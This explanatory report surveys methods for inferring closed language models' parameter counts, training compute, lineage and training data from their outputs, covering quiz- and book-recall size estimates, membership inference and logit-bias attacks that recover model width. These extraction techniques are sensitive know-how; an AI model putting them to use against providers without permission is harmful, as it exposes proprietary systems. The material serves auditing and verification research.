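# Inferring a Model's Training Scale and Origin from Its Outputs

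## What a model's outputs are and what can be asked of them

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. The companies that build the leading models publish little about how they made them, and almost always keep even the number of parameters secret (Nikolić, 2026, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a model's answers to infer its size, the computation that went into it, the models it descends from or imitates, and the texts it learned from. A customer may want to know whether the better of two products is simply the bigger one. Publishers want to know whether a model learned from their books, developers suspect rivals of copying, and governments may one day want to use these methods to check compliance with a treaty.

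### Tokens, parameters and training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary. The service then picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Because an answer is sampled in this way, the same question can produce a different answer next time. The probabilities behind an answer contain far more information than its words.

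Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine those scores, and they are set by training. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Post-training then makes the base model useful through example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. One base model can have many post-trained versions. If the developer has released the weights for download (an "open-weight" model), other people can make more of them.

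A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are instead mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, to process each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. K2-Horizon, another open model, uses 23 billion of its 375 billion, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares it with four other open-weight models that use between 23 and 55 billion parameters per token.

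A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the cost of running such a model depends on the active parameters, while the knowledge it can store depends on the total. An estimate of Kimi K3's size based on what it remembers and one based on what it costs to run could therefore differ 27-fold without either being wrong. The active count also depends on whether it includes the table that converts input tokens into numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives one model's active count as 3.31 billion without the table and 3.75 billion with it.

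### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP. The usual approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

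Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, has 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure 31 times too high. The estimate covers only pretraining and ignores the extra computation needed to relate tokens to one another across long passages.

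Knowing a model's parameter count N is not enough to determine its number of training tokens D. Hoffmann and colleagues' well-known 2022 recommendation is to train on about 20 tokens per active parameter, and the experimental models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) follow it. Kimi K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, and the Qwen3 base model with 3.3 billion active parameters was trained on nearly 11,000. An outsider who knew that Qwen3 model's active parameter count exactly but assumed a ratio of 20 would underestimate its training compute more than 500-fold.

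### Levels of access

A tester with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its weights, code or training records. Services differ considerably in what they return.

The least a tester can have is the model's text alone. Nikolić works with only this, and so does *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026), whose tester does not even know how the model divides text into tokens. A tester with only text can still estimate the model's probabilities by repeating a request. Niu and colleagues give a model the opening words of a passage, ask for the next word many times, and count how often the reply matches the actual next word. Ten requests will usually produce no example of a word whose probability is 1 in 100, so the method also gives partial credit for replies close in meaning. The researchers took 100 samples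 per word on open models but only ten on commercial ones, to limit the cost.

The next level adds the probability of the chosen token. Services report it as a logarithm, called a "logprob". A logprob of 0 means certainty, about −0.7 means 50 per cent and about −4.6 means 1 per cent. A tester can get this probability from a single request, but would need hundreds of requests to estimate it from text alone.

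Top-k access adds the most likely tokens that the service did not choose. Models that support the feature can return up to 20 of them, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference. The reference also documents a control called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to any token's logit before the choice. A tester can work out the original probability of every token in the vocabulary by biasing one token after another and observing how the reported probabilities change. Two research groups used this in 2024 to recover the width of commercial models' internal representations. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers then began to restrict these features, perhaps in response.

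Measuring response timing requires no special feature. Ellis and colleagues measure the delay before the first token of an answer, which grows with the size of the model and the length of the input.

Text counts as "outputs alone". So do token probabilities, where a service returns them, because the model computes them for every answer. Logit bias is a borderline case because the tester uses it to interfere with the choice of token. Timing is also borderline because it depends on the provider's chips, software and traffic as well as on the model, so faster hardware would change it even if the model stayed the same. The token counts that OpenAI returns with each answer, including a count of hidden reasoning tokens, are borderline too because they are accounting data about the answer.

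The strongest models now seem to expose less than the chosen token's probability, which Ellis and colleagues say most commercial services still provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs whenever the model reasons before answering, and two models in the family, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not allow reasoning to be turned off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias. For Google's models, Dong (2025) announced logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A reply to a later forum post by J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, said that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended. A tester examining a leading closed model can probably expect to have only its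 text and response times.

Reasoning that can't be turned off also interferes with some text-only methods. Nikolić's method requires the model to name the next word of a famous book without reasoning first, because hidden reasoning could raise its score for reasons unrelated to size. The study therefore excluded Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 would also have to be excluded because they always reason.

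### Five questions

The methods answer five different questions, and they need different things from the tester.

- How large is the model? The answer is a parameter count, or often just a lower bound. The tester needs other models of known size for calibration.
- How much compute trained it? No answer from a model contains this number. The tester has to infer it from size or from capability, with an assumption about the training data.
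- Is it the same model as another, or a descendant? Descent, or lineage, means that one model's weights came from the other's by fine-tuning, continued training, merging or compression. The tester needs a particular model to compare against.
- Did it learn from another model's answers? This is distillation. The student copies no weights from the teacher and can have a different size and design.
- Did it see this text? Membership inference, as researchers call it, takes one text at a time. It relies on the tendency of models to give higher probabilities to text they trained on.

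Testing whether two models are the same requires a different method from testing whether one derives from the other. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method for each. "Model equality testing" compares the answers of a commercial service with those of a reference model on the same requests, while ProFLingo uses specially built queries to find out whether one model derives from another. Equality testing suits a customer who suspects that a provider has quietly swapped in a cheaper model. It would do little for a developer who suspects a rival of relabelling the developer's weights, because a round of fine-tuning is enough to change the answers. Even if a test shows that the rival didn't take the weights, the rival may still have trained on the developer's outputs.

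### Tests, false positives and base rates

Three of the five questions (descent, distillation and membership) have yes-or-no answers, and the usual way to answer them is a statistical test. The tester starts with a null hypothesis that there is no connection, for example that the two models are unrelated or that the text was not in the training data. The tester then calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if that probability is below a threshold fixed in advance, conventionally 5 per cent.

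Nikolić uses such a test to decide which of two models is larger. For each of 37 famous texts, the test takes the difference between the two models' accuracy at predicting the next word. Under the null hypothesis, neither model has a consistent advantage, so each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test flips the signs in many combinations and counts how often the total is at least as high as the observed total.

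The test's 5 per cent significance level limits how often it wrongly finds one model more accurate than another. Concluding that the more accurate model is also larger requires a further assumption, and the level does not account for how often that assumption fails. Nikolić tried the test on all 342 ordered pairs of 19 dense models whose sizes are public. It detected 87 per cent of the cases in which the first model was larger, and 91 per cent of its positive results were correct. Given the published sizes, those figures imply about 14 false positives among the 178 pairs in which the first model was not larger, a rate of about 8 per cent, somewhat above the nominal 5.

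The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. It can be very different from the chance that a flagged suspect is innocent, though many readers confuse the two. Suppose that 1 suspect in 100 is guilty, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent. Among 10,000 suspects, it flags 90 of the 100 who are guilty and 99 of the 9,900 who are innocent. Of the 189 flagged suspects, 90 are guilty, so a flagged suspect has about a 48 per cent chance of being guilty.

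The figure is low because the base rate, the share of suspects who were guilty to begin with, is low. A flag from this test multiplies the odds of guilt by 90, the ratio of its true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, so odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99. If other evidence had already reduced the suspects to a group in which 1 in 10 was guilty, the probability of guilt after the same flag would be 91 per cent.

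Real tests are often weaker than the one in the example. On three commercial models, Niu and colleagues caught on average 42 per cent of the texts that had been in the training data, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A flag from their test multiplies the odds that a text was in the training data by about 8. Half the texts in their benchmark were training texts, so a flag there would be right 89 per cent of the time. If a publisher checked an archive in which 1 text in 100 had been in the training data, a flag would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

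False-positive rates are estimates, often based on few cases. The benchmark in that experiment had 120 texts from outside the training data, so a false-positive rate of 5 per cent corresponds to only six texts. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no false alarms in 100 innocent cases can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate is below 3 per cent. Claiming a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 innocent cases. Innocent texts for a membership test are easy to collect, but a test of descent needs pairs of unrelated models, and the same few model families recur across those pairs.

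### Silent and concealing developers

Most published tests assume that the developer discloses nothing but has not altered the model to defeat the test. Nikolić states this assumption explicitly and notes that if a developer trained a model to forget famous public-domain books, perhaps for copyright reasons, the method would underestimate the model's size. Error rates measured under this assumption do not apply to a developer who is trying to conceal something. The share of guilty cases caught is the rate most likely to drop sharply, so a clean result from such a developer is weak evidence of innocence.

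Someone could also forge evidence by making one model's outputs look like another's. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) shows that one known marker, a linear pattern in a model's token probabilities, can be copied from one model onto the outputs of another. The paper proposes a replacement that is much harder to fake. A model's final layers confine its logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and a forger without the weights would, by any known method, first have to fit that ellipse from outputs. The time this takes grows with the sixth power of the model's internal width, so doubling the width makes it 64 times slower. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse for a model with 1 million parameters. Checking a suspect output takes much less computation, but it requires the probabilities of the entire vocabulary, which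 is far more than the leading closed services now return.

It can be hard for an outside tester to tell whether a developer is deliberately concealing evidence or just not providing it. A company that withdraws logprobs may be protecting trade secrets or simplifying its product, and the tester loses the same evidence either way. An accused developer or a state that has breached a treaty has a clearer motive to conceal evidence, and published error rates are least reliable in these cases.

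## Estimating parameter count from memorised facts and texts

Without looking anything up, a model can give the founding year of an obscure museum only if training stored that year in its parameters. Stored facts take up room, so a model that recalls a great many of them must have many parameters. Two methods from 2026 use this idea to estimate the size of closed models from their text alone. One uses quiz questions, and the other has the model supply the next word of famous books. Their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of about 18.

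### How much a parameter can store

The argument applies only to facts that a model cannot work out from other knowledge, such as the year a museum opened. It does not apply to sums, because a model can calculate one it has never seen. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates that the opening year contains about 9 bits of information. Common sense narrows the year to about 500 candidates, and identifying the right one takes nine yes-or-no questions, each worth one bit.

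In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) measured how many bits a parameter can hold by training models on artificial facts with known information content. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the experiment that uses computer-generated biographies. Each biography carries about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. A model's capacity is the number of bits it reliably recalls divided by its parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters could hold about 42 million such biographies. Li also cites Morris and colleagues, who got about 3.6 bits per parameter with a different method.

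The figure of 2 bits per parameter assumes that each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures it falls to 1 bit, according to the summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). Storing each parameter in 8 bits loses almost no knowledge, but storing it in 4 bits cuts capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token but held about three-quarters as much knowledge as a dense model of the same total size, so capacity follows the total parameter count.

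A quiz score directly gives only a very weak lower bound on parameter count. Li's quiz has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each a perfect score would prove that the model stores 12,600 bits, which takes 6,300 parameters. The quiz is informative only because its questions are a sample of a larger set of facts. A model that knows half of the obscure museums in the quiz probably knows about half of all equally obscure museums. Nobody has counted the facts at each level of obscurity, so the conversion from score to size has to be based on models of known size. The result is a statistical estimate that can be too high or too low.

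### The quiz

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six "landmark" models that range from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and questions that none of the six answers correctly make up tier 7. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but it could not reliably write hard ones. About 82 per cent of its questions fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications.

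Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. In the current version of the paper, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores 0. An answer to a question about a researcher scores 0.5 if it names the right field but gives no supporting detail. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 |
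|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 51% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | Peter Druschel's research field | 26% | 71% | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 30% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | Jeffrey Helt's research field | 1% | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 1% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
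| Average | | 39% | 57% | 69% | 83% |

Each tier separates models within a certain size range and is too easy or too hard for the rest. The average score across tiers rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size.

Tier 7, the hardest, contributes little to the estimate of parameter count. SmolLM2-360M, with 0.36 billion parameters, answered 18 per cent of its questions correctly, almost as many as GPT-5.5 and more than DeepSeek V3. A model that small cannot have memorised more of these facts than DeepSeek V3, so much of its score must come from lucky guesses. Li accepts that guessing explains part of the tier 7 results.

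### From score to size

Li fitted the line

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

where A is the score as a fraction and N the total number of parameters in billions. On 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 0.135 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, α came out at 0.159 and β at 0.242. The line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turns the formula round:

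N = 10^((A − β) / α)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.826. Subtracting 0.242 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Because the score is in the exponent, shifting it by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 16 per cent, and shifting it by ten points changes the estimate 4.3-fold.

Li checked the formula by leaving out each open model in turn, refitting the line to the other 92 and predicting the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 per cent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 per cent. The 90 per cent prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate, which corresponds to a difference of only eight points in score either way.

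These error rates are probably too favourable. Li tested 100 open models of known size but left seven out of the fit, because they refused pathologically often or because post-training had degraded them. Someone testing a closed model can count its refusals but cannot tell whether post-training has damaged its recall. On all 100 models, size accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variation in scores. Li's full results include estimates of 16 billion parameters for MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion, and 8 billion for Nex-AGI's DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1, which has 671 billion.

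The method can also greatly overestimate a model's size. It estimates 1.5 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion, and its estimate for GLM-4.6 is nearly three times too high. Li attributes deviations like these to post-training, distillation and refusals. Training data could also cause them. Li found that models know a fact when many web pages state that particular fact, which is why they know the founding years of journals much better than those of towns. A model trained on text that repeats such facts more often would score higher than another model of the same size.

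For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts the score better than the active count does, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. *Sanity-Checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026), a replication of the paper's first version posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that these R² values exaggerate the difference. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² whatever the true relationship. The typical prediction error was 1.69-fold with active parameters and 1.49-fold with total parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence still agree with Li's conclusion, because they found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones scores like a dense model of 600 billion, not one of 37 billion.

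### Recall per parameter over time

Researchers can use older models to calibrate a size test for newer ones only if the amount memorised by a model of a given size stays about the same from year to year. Most abilities improve over time even at a fixed size. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among models of the same size. According to an earlier finding, the "densing law", capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months.

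At that rate, scores on Li's quiz would rise by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Benjamin and Lawrence had already tested the corresponding result in the paper's first version by controlling for developer and model family, dropping the landmark models and changing the scoring. The trend stayed close to zero. They object only to Li's statement that the result falsifies the densing law, which was never meant to cover factual recall.

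Factual recall per parameter has therefore not measurably improved, and this is the best-supported finding in the paper. A drift too small for the data to detect could still affect size estimates. If the drift were at the top of the confidence interval, a model would seem about 1.8 times the size of an equally large model from a year earlier.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated widely on Twitter. That version used a different scoring rule, which subtracted a full point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot and are usually wrong, so they could score far below zero on the hard tiers. The paper said it kept these negative tier scores, but Benjamin and Lawrence ran the code and found that it replaced them with zero.

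Replacing negative scores with zero (a "floor") raised the scores of small models much more than those of large ones. With the floor, models below 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 on average, and those above 500 billion about 0.57. Without it, the averages were −0.39 and 0.51. Removing the floor made the line through the scores about twice as steep, so each point above the largest open models corresponded to far fewer additional parameters.

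Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who share a name with another well-cited researcher. Others had several correct answers. For example, Greenland was the expected answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They do not believe the new estimate either, and present it as evidence that the method depends too much on choices about scoring.

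Results for models of known size do not clearly show which rule is better. The corrections lowered the estimate for Kimi K2.5 from 3.1 trillion parameters to 680 billion, which is closer to its actual size of about 1 trillion. But removing the floor worsened the overall fit to the open models, reducing R² from 0.917 to 0.815.

Li replied below the post that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. He listed ten combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Given that spread, he wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

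The revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 ambiguous questions and gives a band around each estimate. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li's reply had estimated 7.6 trillion, also without the penalty. According to the revised paper, removing the ambiguous questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5 per cent, so most of the fall came from other changes between the two versions.

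Li chose the no-penalty rule because it leaves nothing to adjust, even though it does not fit the open models best. With the floor in place, penalties from 0 to 2 points all give an R² between 0.91 and 0.94, but the choice of penalty changes the estimates for individual closed models two- to threefold. The fit to open models therefore cannot establish which rule is right for a closed one. The published band accounts only for the scatter of open models around one line, so the real uncertainty about GPT-5.5 is wider.

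### Refusals and reasoning mode

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Losing ten points to refusals makes a model's estimated parameter count 4.3 times smaller. This probably affected the estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus series, which Li tested with reasoning off.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
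| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

The table's estimate for Anthropic's Opus model falls more than fivefold in two releases, which Li attributes to the later versions refusing far more often. The estimates support him when they include a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer, which favours models that refuse over models that guess. The penalty raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

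The contrast between two of Anthropic's Sonnet models is even larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent of the tier 5 questions, and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85 per cent. Their overall scores of 72.6 and 51.1 per cent correspond to a 22-fold difference in estimated size. Nobody can calculate from these scores how much of that difference is real, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. Li describes the estimates for models that refuse many questions as lower bounds. The overestimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash shows that this is too strong, because a model could refuse many questions and still know so much for its size that its estimate is too high.

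Reasoning before answering has a smaller effect on average. Li compared 30 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the score for 18 of them, and the average gain was 2.3 points, enough to make a model look about 40 per cent larger. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in tier 7, which fits the idea that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts but doesn't add new ones.

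Reasoning can change an individual model's result far more than it does on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, is estimated at 181 billion with reasoning off and 2.2 trillion with it on, a 12-fold difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell 11 points with reasoning on, which Li attributes largely to more refusals. A tester who can turn reasoning off can at least run the quiz both ways and see whether the results agree, but this is impossible for a model that always reasons.

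### The next word of famous books

Nikolić published a different method in May 2026. It relies on texts that practically every developer's training data contains, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Larger models are better at continuing these texts word for word. The method needs no quiz questions, graders or penalties.

The test samples passages of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, at random places in each of 37 famous texts. It asks the model for the next word with five differently phrased prompts and counts a success if any reply is right. Four recent, obscure texts provide a baseline for how well the model predicts text it has not memorised. For each famous text and passage length, the test records the accuracy both as measured and with the baseline subtracted. This produces 444 numbers per model and takes 123,000 requests.

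Nikolić then reduces the 444 numbers to one with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. The analysis knows nothing about size. Nikolić assumes that size is the main reason why models differ in these accuracies, so that a model's position z on this scale reflects its size. The fit to 19 dense open models, with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, is

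N = 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

with N in billions, so each step of 1 in z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and repeated the whole procedure without it, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

For mixture-of-experts models and closed models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound. This is the higher of half the formula's estimate and the size of the largest dense open model that the target significantly outperforms in the sign-flipping test, which decides which of two models is larger. That test first averages the results for the six passage lengths from each book. A model that saw many copies of *Moby Dick* will do well at every length, so the six results are not independent evidence. The test therefore flips the sign of a whole book at a time (a "blocked" test), so that each book counts once.

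On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, every lower bound was below the size that Nikolić lists, and most were far below it. The bound was 11 per cent of the listed size for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5, and 86 per cent for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, which was the tightest. The WizardLM-2 result is doubtful because Nikolić lists the model at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, while Li lists Mixtral 8x22B, which has the same label, at 141 billion. If WizardLM-2 is also that size, its bound of 151 billion is too high and the method failed on one of the 16 models.

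Before halving, the median estimate for the 16 models is 43 per cent of the true total. Nikolić expected a shortfall because only some of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters contribute to each prediction. The same reasoning should apply to facts, but mixture-of-experts models score slightly better on Li's quiz than dense models of the same total size. Neither paper explains the difference.

Storage capacity does not limit how much a model remembers of famous books. Even if the 37 texts contained 5 million words and each word took 10 bits, all 50 million bits would fit into 25 million parameters at 2 bits each. The smallest model in the calibration has 8 billion parameters. Larger models do recite more, but this is an observed pattern that doesn't follow from the capacity bound, and it could fail for a developer who trained differently from the rest.

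Nikolić tested one version of this worry. If all developers used the famous texts in similar amounts, the same texts should be easy for every model. Across 56 models, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the texts by difficulty was 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the texts' relative frequencies are similar across developers, but it does not show that the overall amounts are. A developer who trained on ten times as many copies of every text would get higher accuracy on all of them without changing their order.

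### Where the two methods disagree

Both papers cover GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for Li are from the revised version.

| Model | Li: estimate and 90% band | Nikolić: estimate before halving | Nikolić: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68–6.9) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.50–5.1), reasoning on | 866 billion | 433 billion |

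Li's estimate for Opus 4.6 with reasoning off, as in Nikolić's tests, is 1.3 trillion parameters, only 1.5 times Nikolić's estimate. For GPT-5.4, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of six.

The estimates in the table do not strictly contradict each other, because a model with 2.2 trillion parameters does have more than 111 billion. But the lower bounds for open mixture-of-experts models ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. If GPT-4.1's bound is within that range, the model has between about 130 billion and 1 trillion parameters, while Li's band for it starts at 680 billion. The two ranges overlap only between 680 billion and 1 trillion. If the true size is there, GPT-4.1 is one of the models for which Nikolić's bound is loosest, and Li's estimate of 2.2 trillion is at least twice too high.

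The methods also disagree about which model is larger. Li's scores rank GPT-4.1 above Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's estimate for Opus 4.6 is seven times that for GPT-4.1. Refusals could explain part of the disagreement, since they lower Claude's quiz scores and hardly affect GPT-4.1's. OpenAI's models would score lower on Nikolić's test if training discouraged them from reciting books or if they were actually smaller, and the answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

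The same problem appears between model generations. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, Li's score fell by 7.2 points, which implies a model almost three times smaller, while Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters. A single estimate from either method is therefore weak evidence about a closed model's size. Agreement between them, as for Opus 4.6, is stronger evidence because different factors can distort each method.

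The main alternative, used by the research organisation Epoch AI, is to estimate a model's size from its price, how fast it produces text and assumptions about hardware costs. Li puts the uncertainty of this approach at a factor of two or more, because outsiders do not know which chips a provider uses, how many requests it processes together or how precisely it stores the parameters. The provider's profit margin is also unknown. Li concedes that his own interval is wider still and suggests combining the two approaches. This would need care for mixture-of-experts models, since prices reflect the number of active parameters, while factual recall reflects the total number.

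### A possible test above 1.6 trillion parameters

Li's estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond the data. The largest open model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the next largest have about 1 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the largest open model's parameter count.

Testing Kimi K3 could now show whether the line continues. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and its size of 2.8 trillion parameters is public. Neither Li's nor Nikolić's published results include it. Kimi K3 always reasons, and only Li's quiz can handle such a model. The formula predicts a score of about 79 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of about 71 to 87. A score well outside that range would be evidence that the line bends above 1.6 trillion parameters.

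The test would need new questions. Li's are public, and Stanford AIMS's database entry *IKP* also includes models' answers to individual questions, so K3 and later models may have trained on them. Li says generating a new set takes a few hours of computing.

A score near 79 per cent for K3 would support the extrapolation for Moonshot's models more than for other developers' models. Li's formula already estimates four earlier Kimi models, each with about 1 trillion parameters, at 0.7 to 1.4 times their true size. The calibration includes no open model from Anthropic, so a good result for K3 would provide little evidence of how Claude's refusals or training data distort its score.

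## Reading a model's architecture from token probabilities and timing

Training data and refusals can distort size estimates based on what a model remembers. With enough token probabilities, a tester can work out the model's width regardless of what the model knows. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. Response times give a rough idea of the model's depth, the number of layers. Width and depth together give an approximate parameter count.

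### The softmax bottleneck

Before choosing a token, a model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The last layer then computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary, each a fixed weighted sum of those *d* numbers. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

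Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its last layer maps the hidden vector (a, b) to the logits a, b, a + b and 2a.

| Hidden vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, 7) | 4 | 7 | 11 | 8 |

The logits in the third row are twice those in the first plus those in the second. Any further row is also a combination of the first two, because the model computes each row from only two numbers. No prompt could make this model produce the logits 1, 3, 4 and 5. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. A tester can therefore find the model's width by collecting rows until the rank stops rising.

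Services return logprobs instead of logits, but the difference hardly matters. Each logprob is the logit minus a constant shared by every token in that row, and subtracting the row's average removes that constant.

Rounding matters more, because it prevents any row from being an exact combination of others. Testers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each extra dimension contributes, and look for a sharp drop in that contribution. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open models and got within 1 of the true width for five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

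### Widths recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues used the logit bias option that several commercial services offered to reconstruct the logits of the whole vocabulary, which no service returned directly. With OpenAI's permission, they measured the widths of five of its models.

| Model | Width | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
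| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

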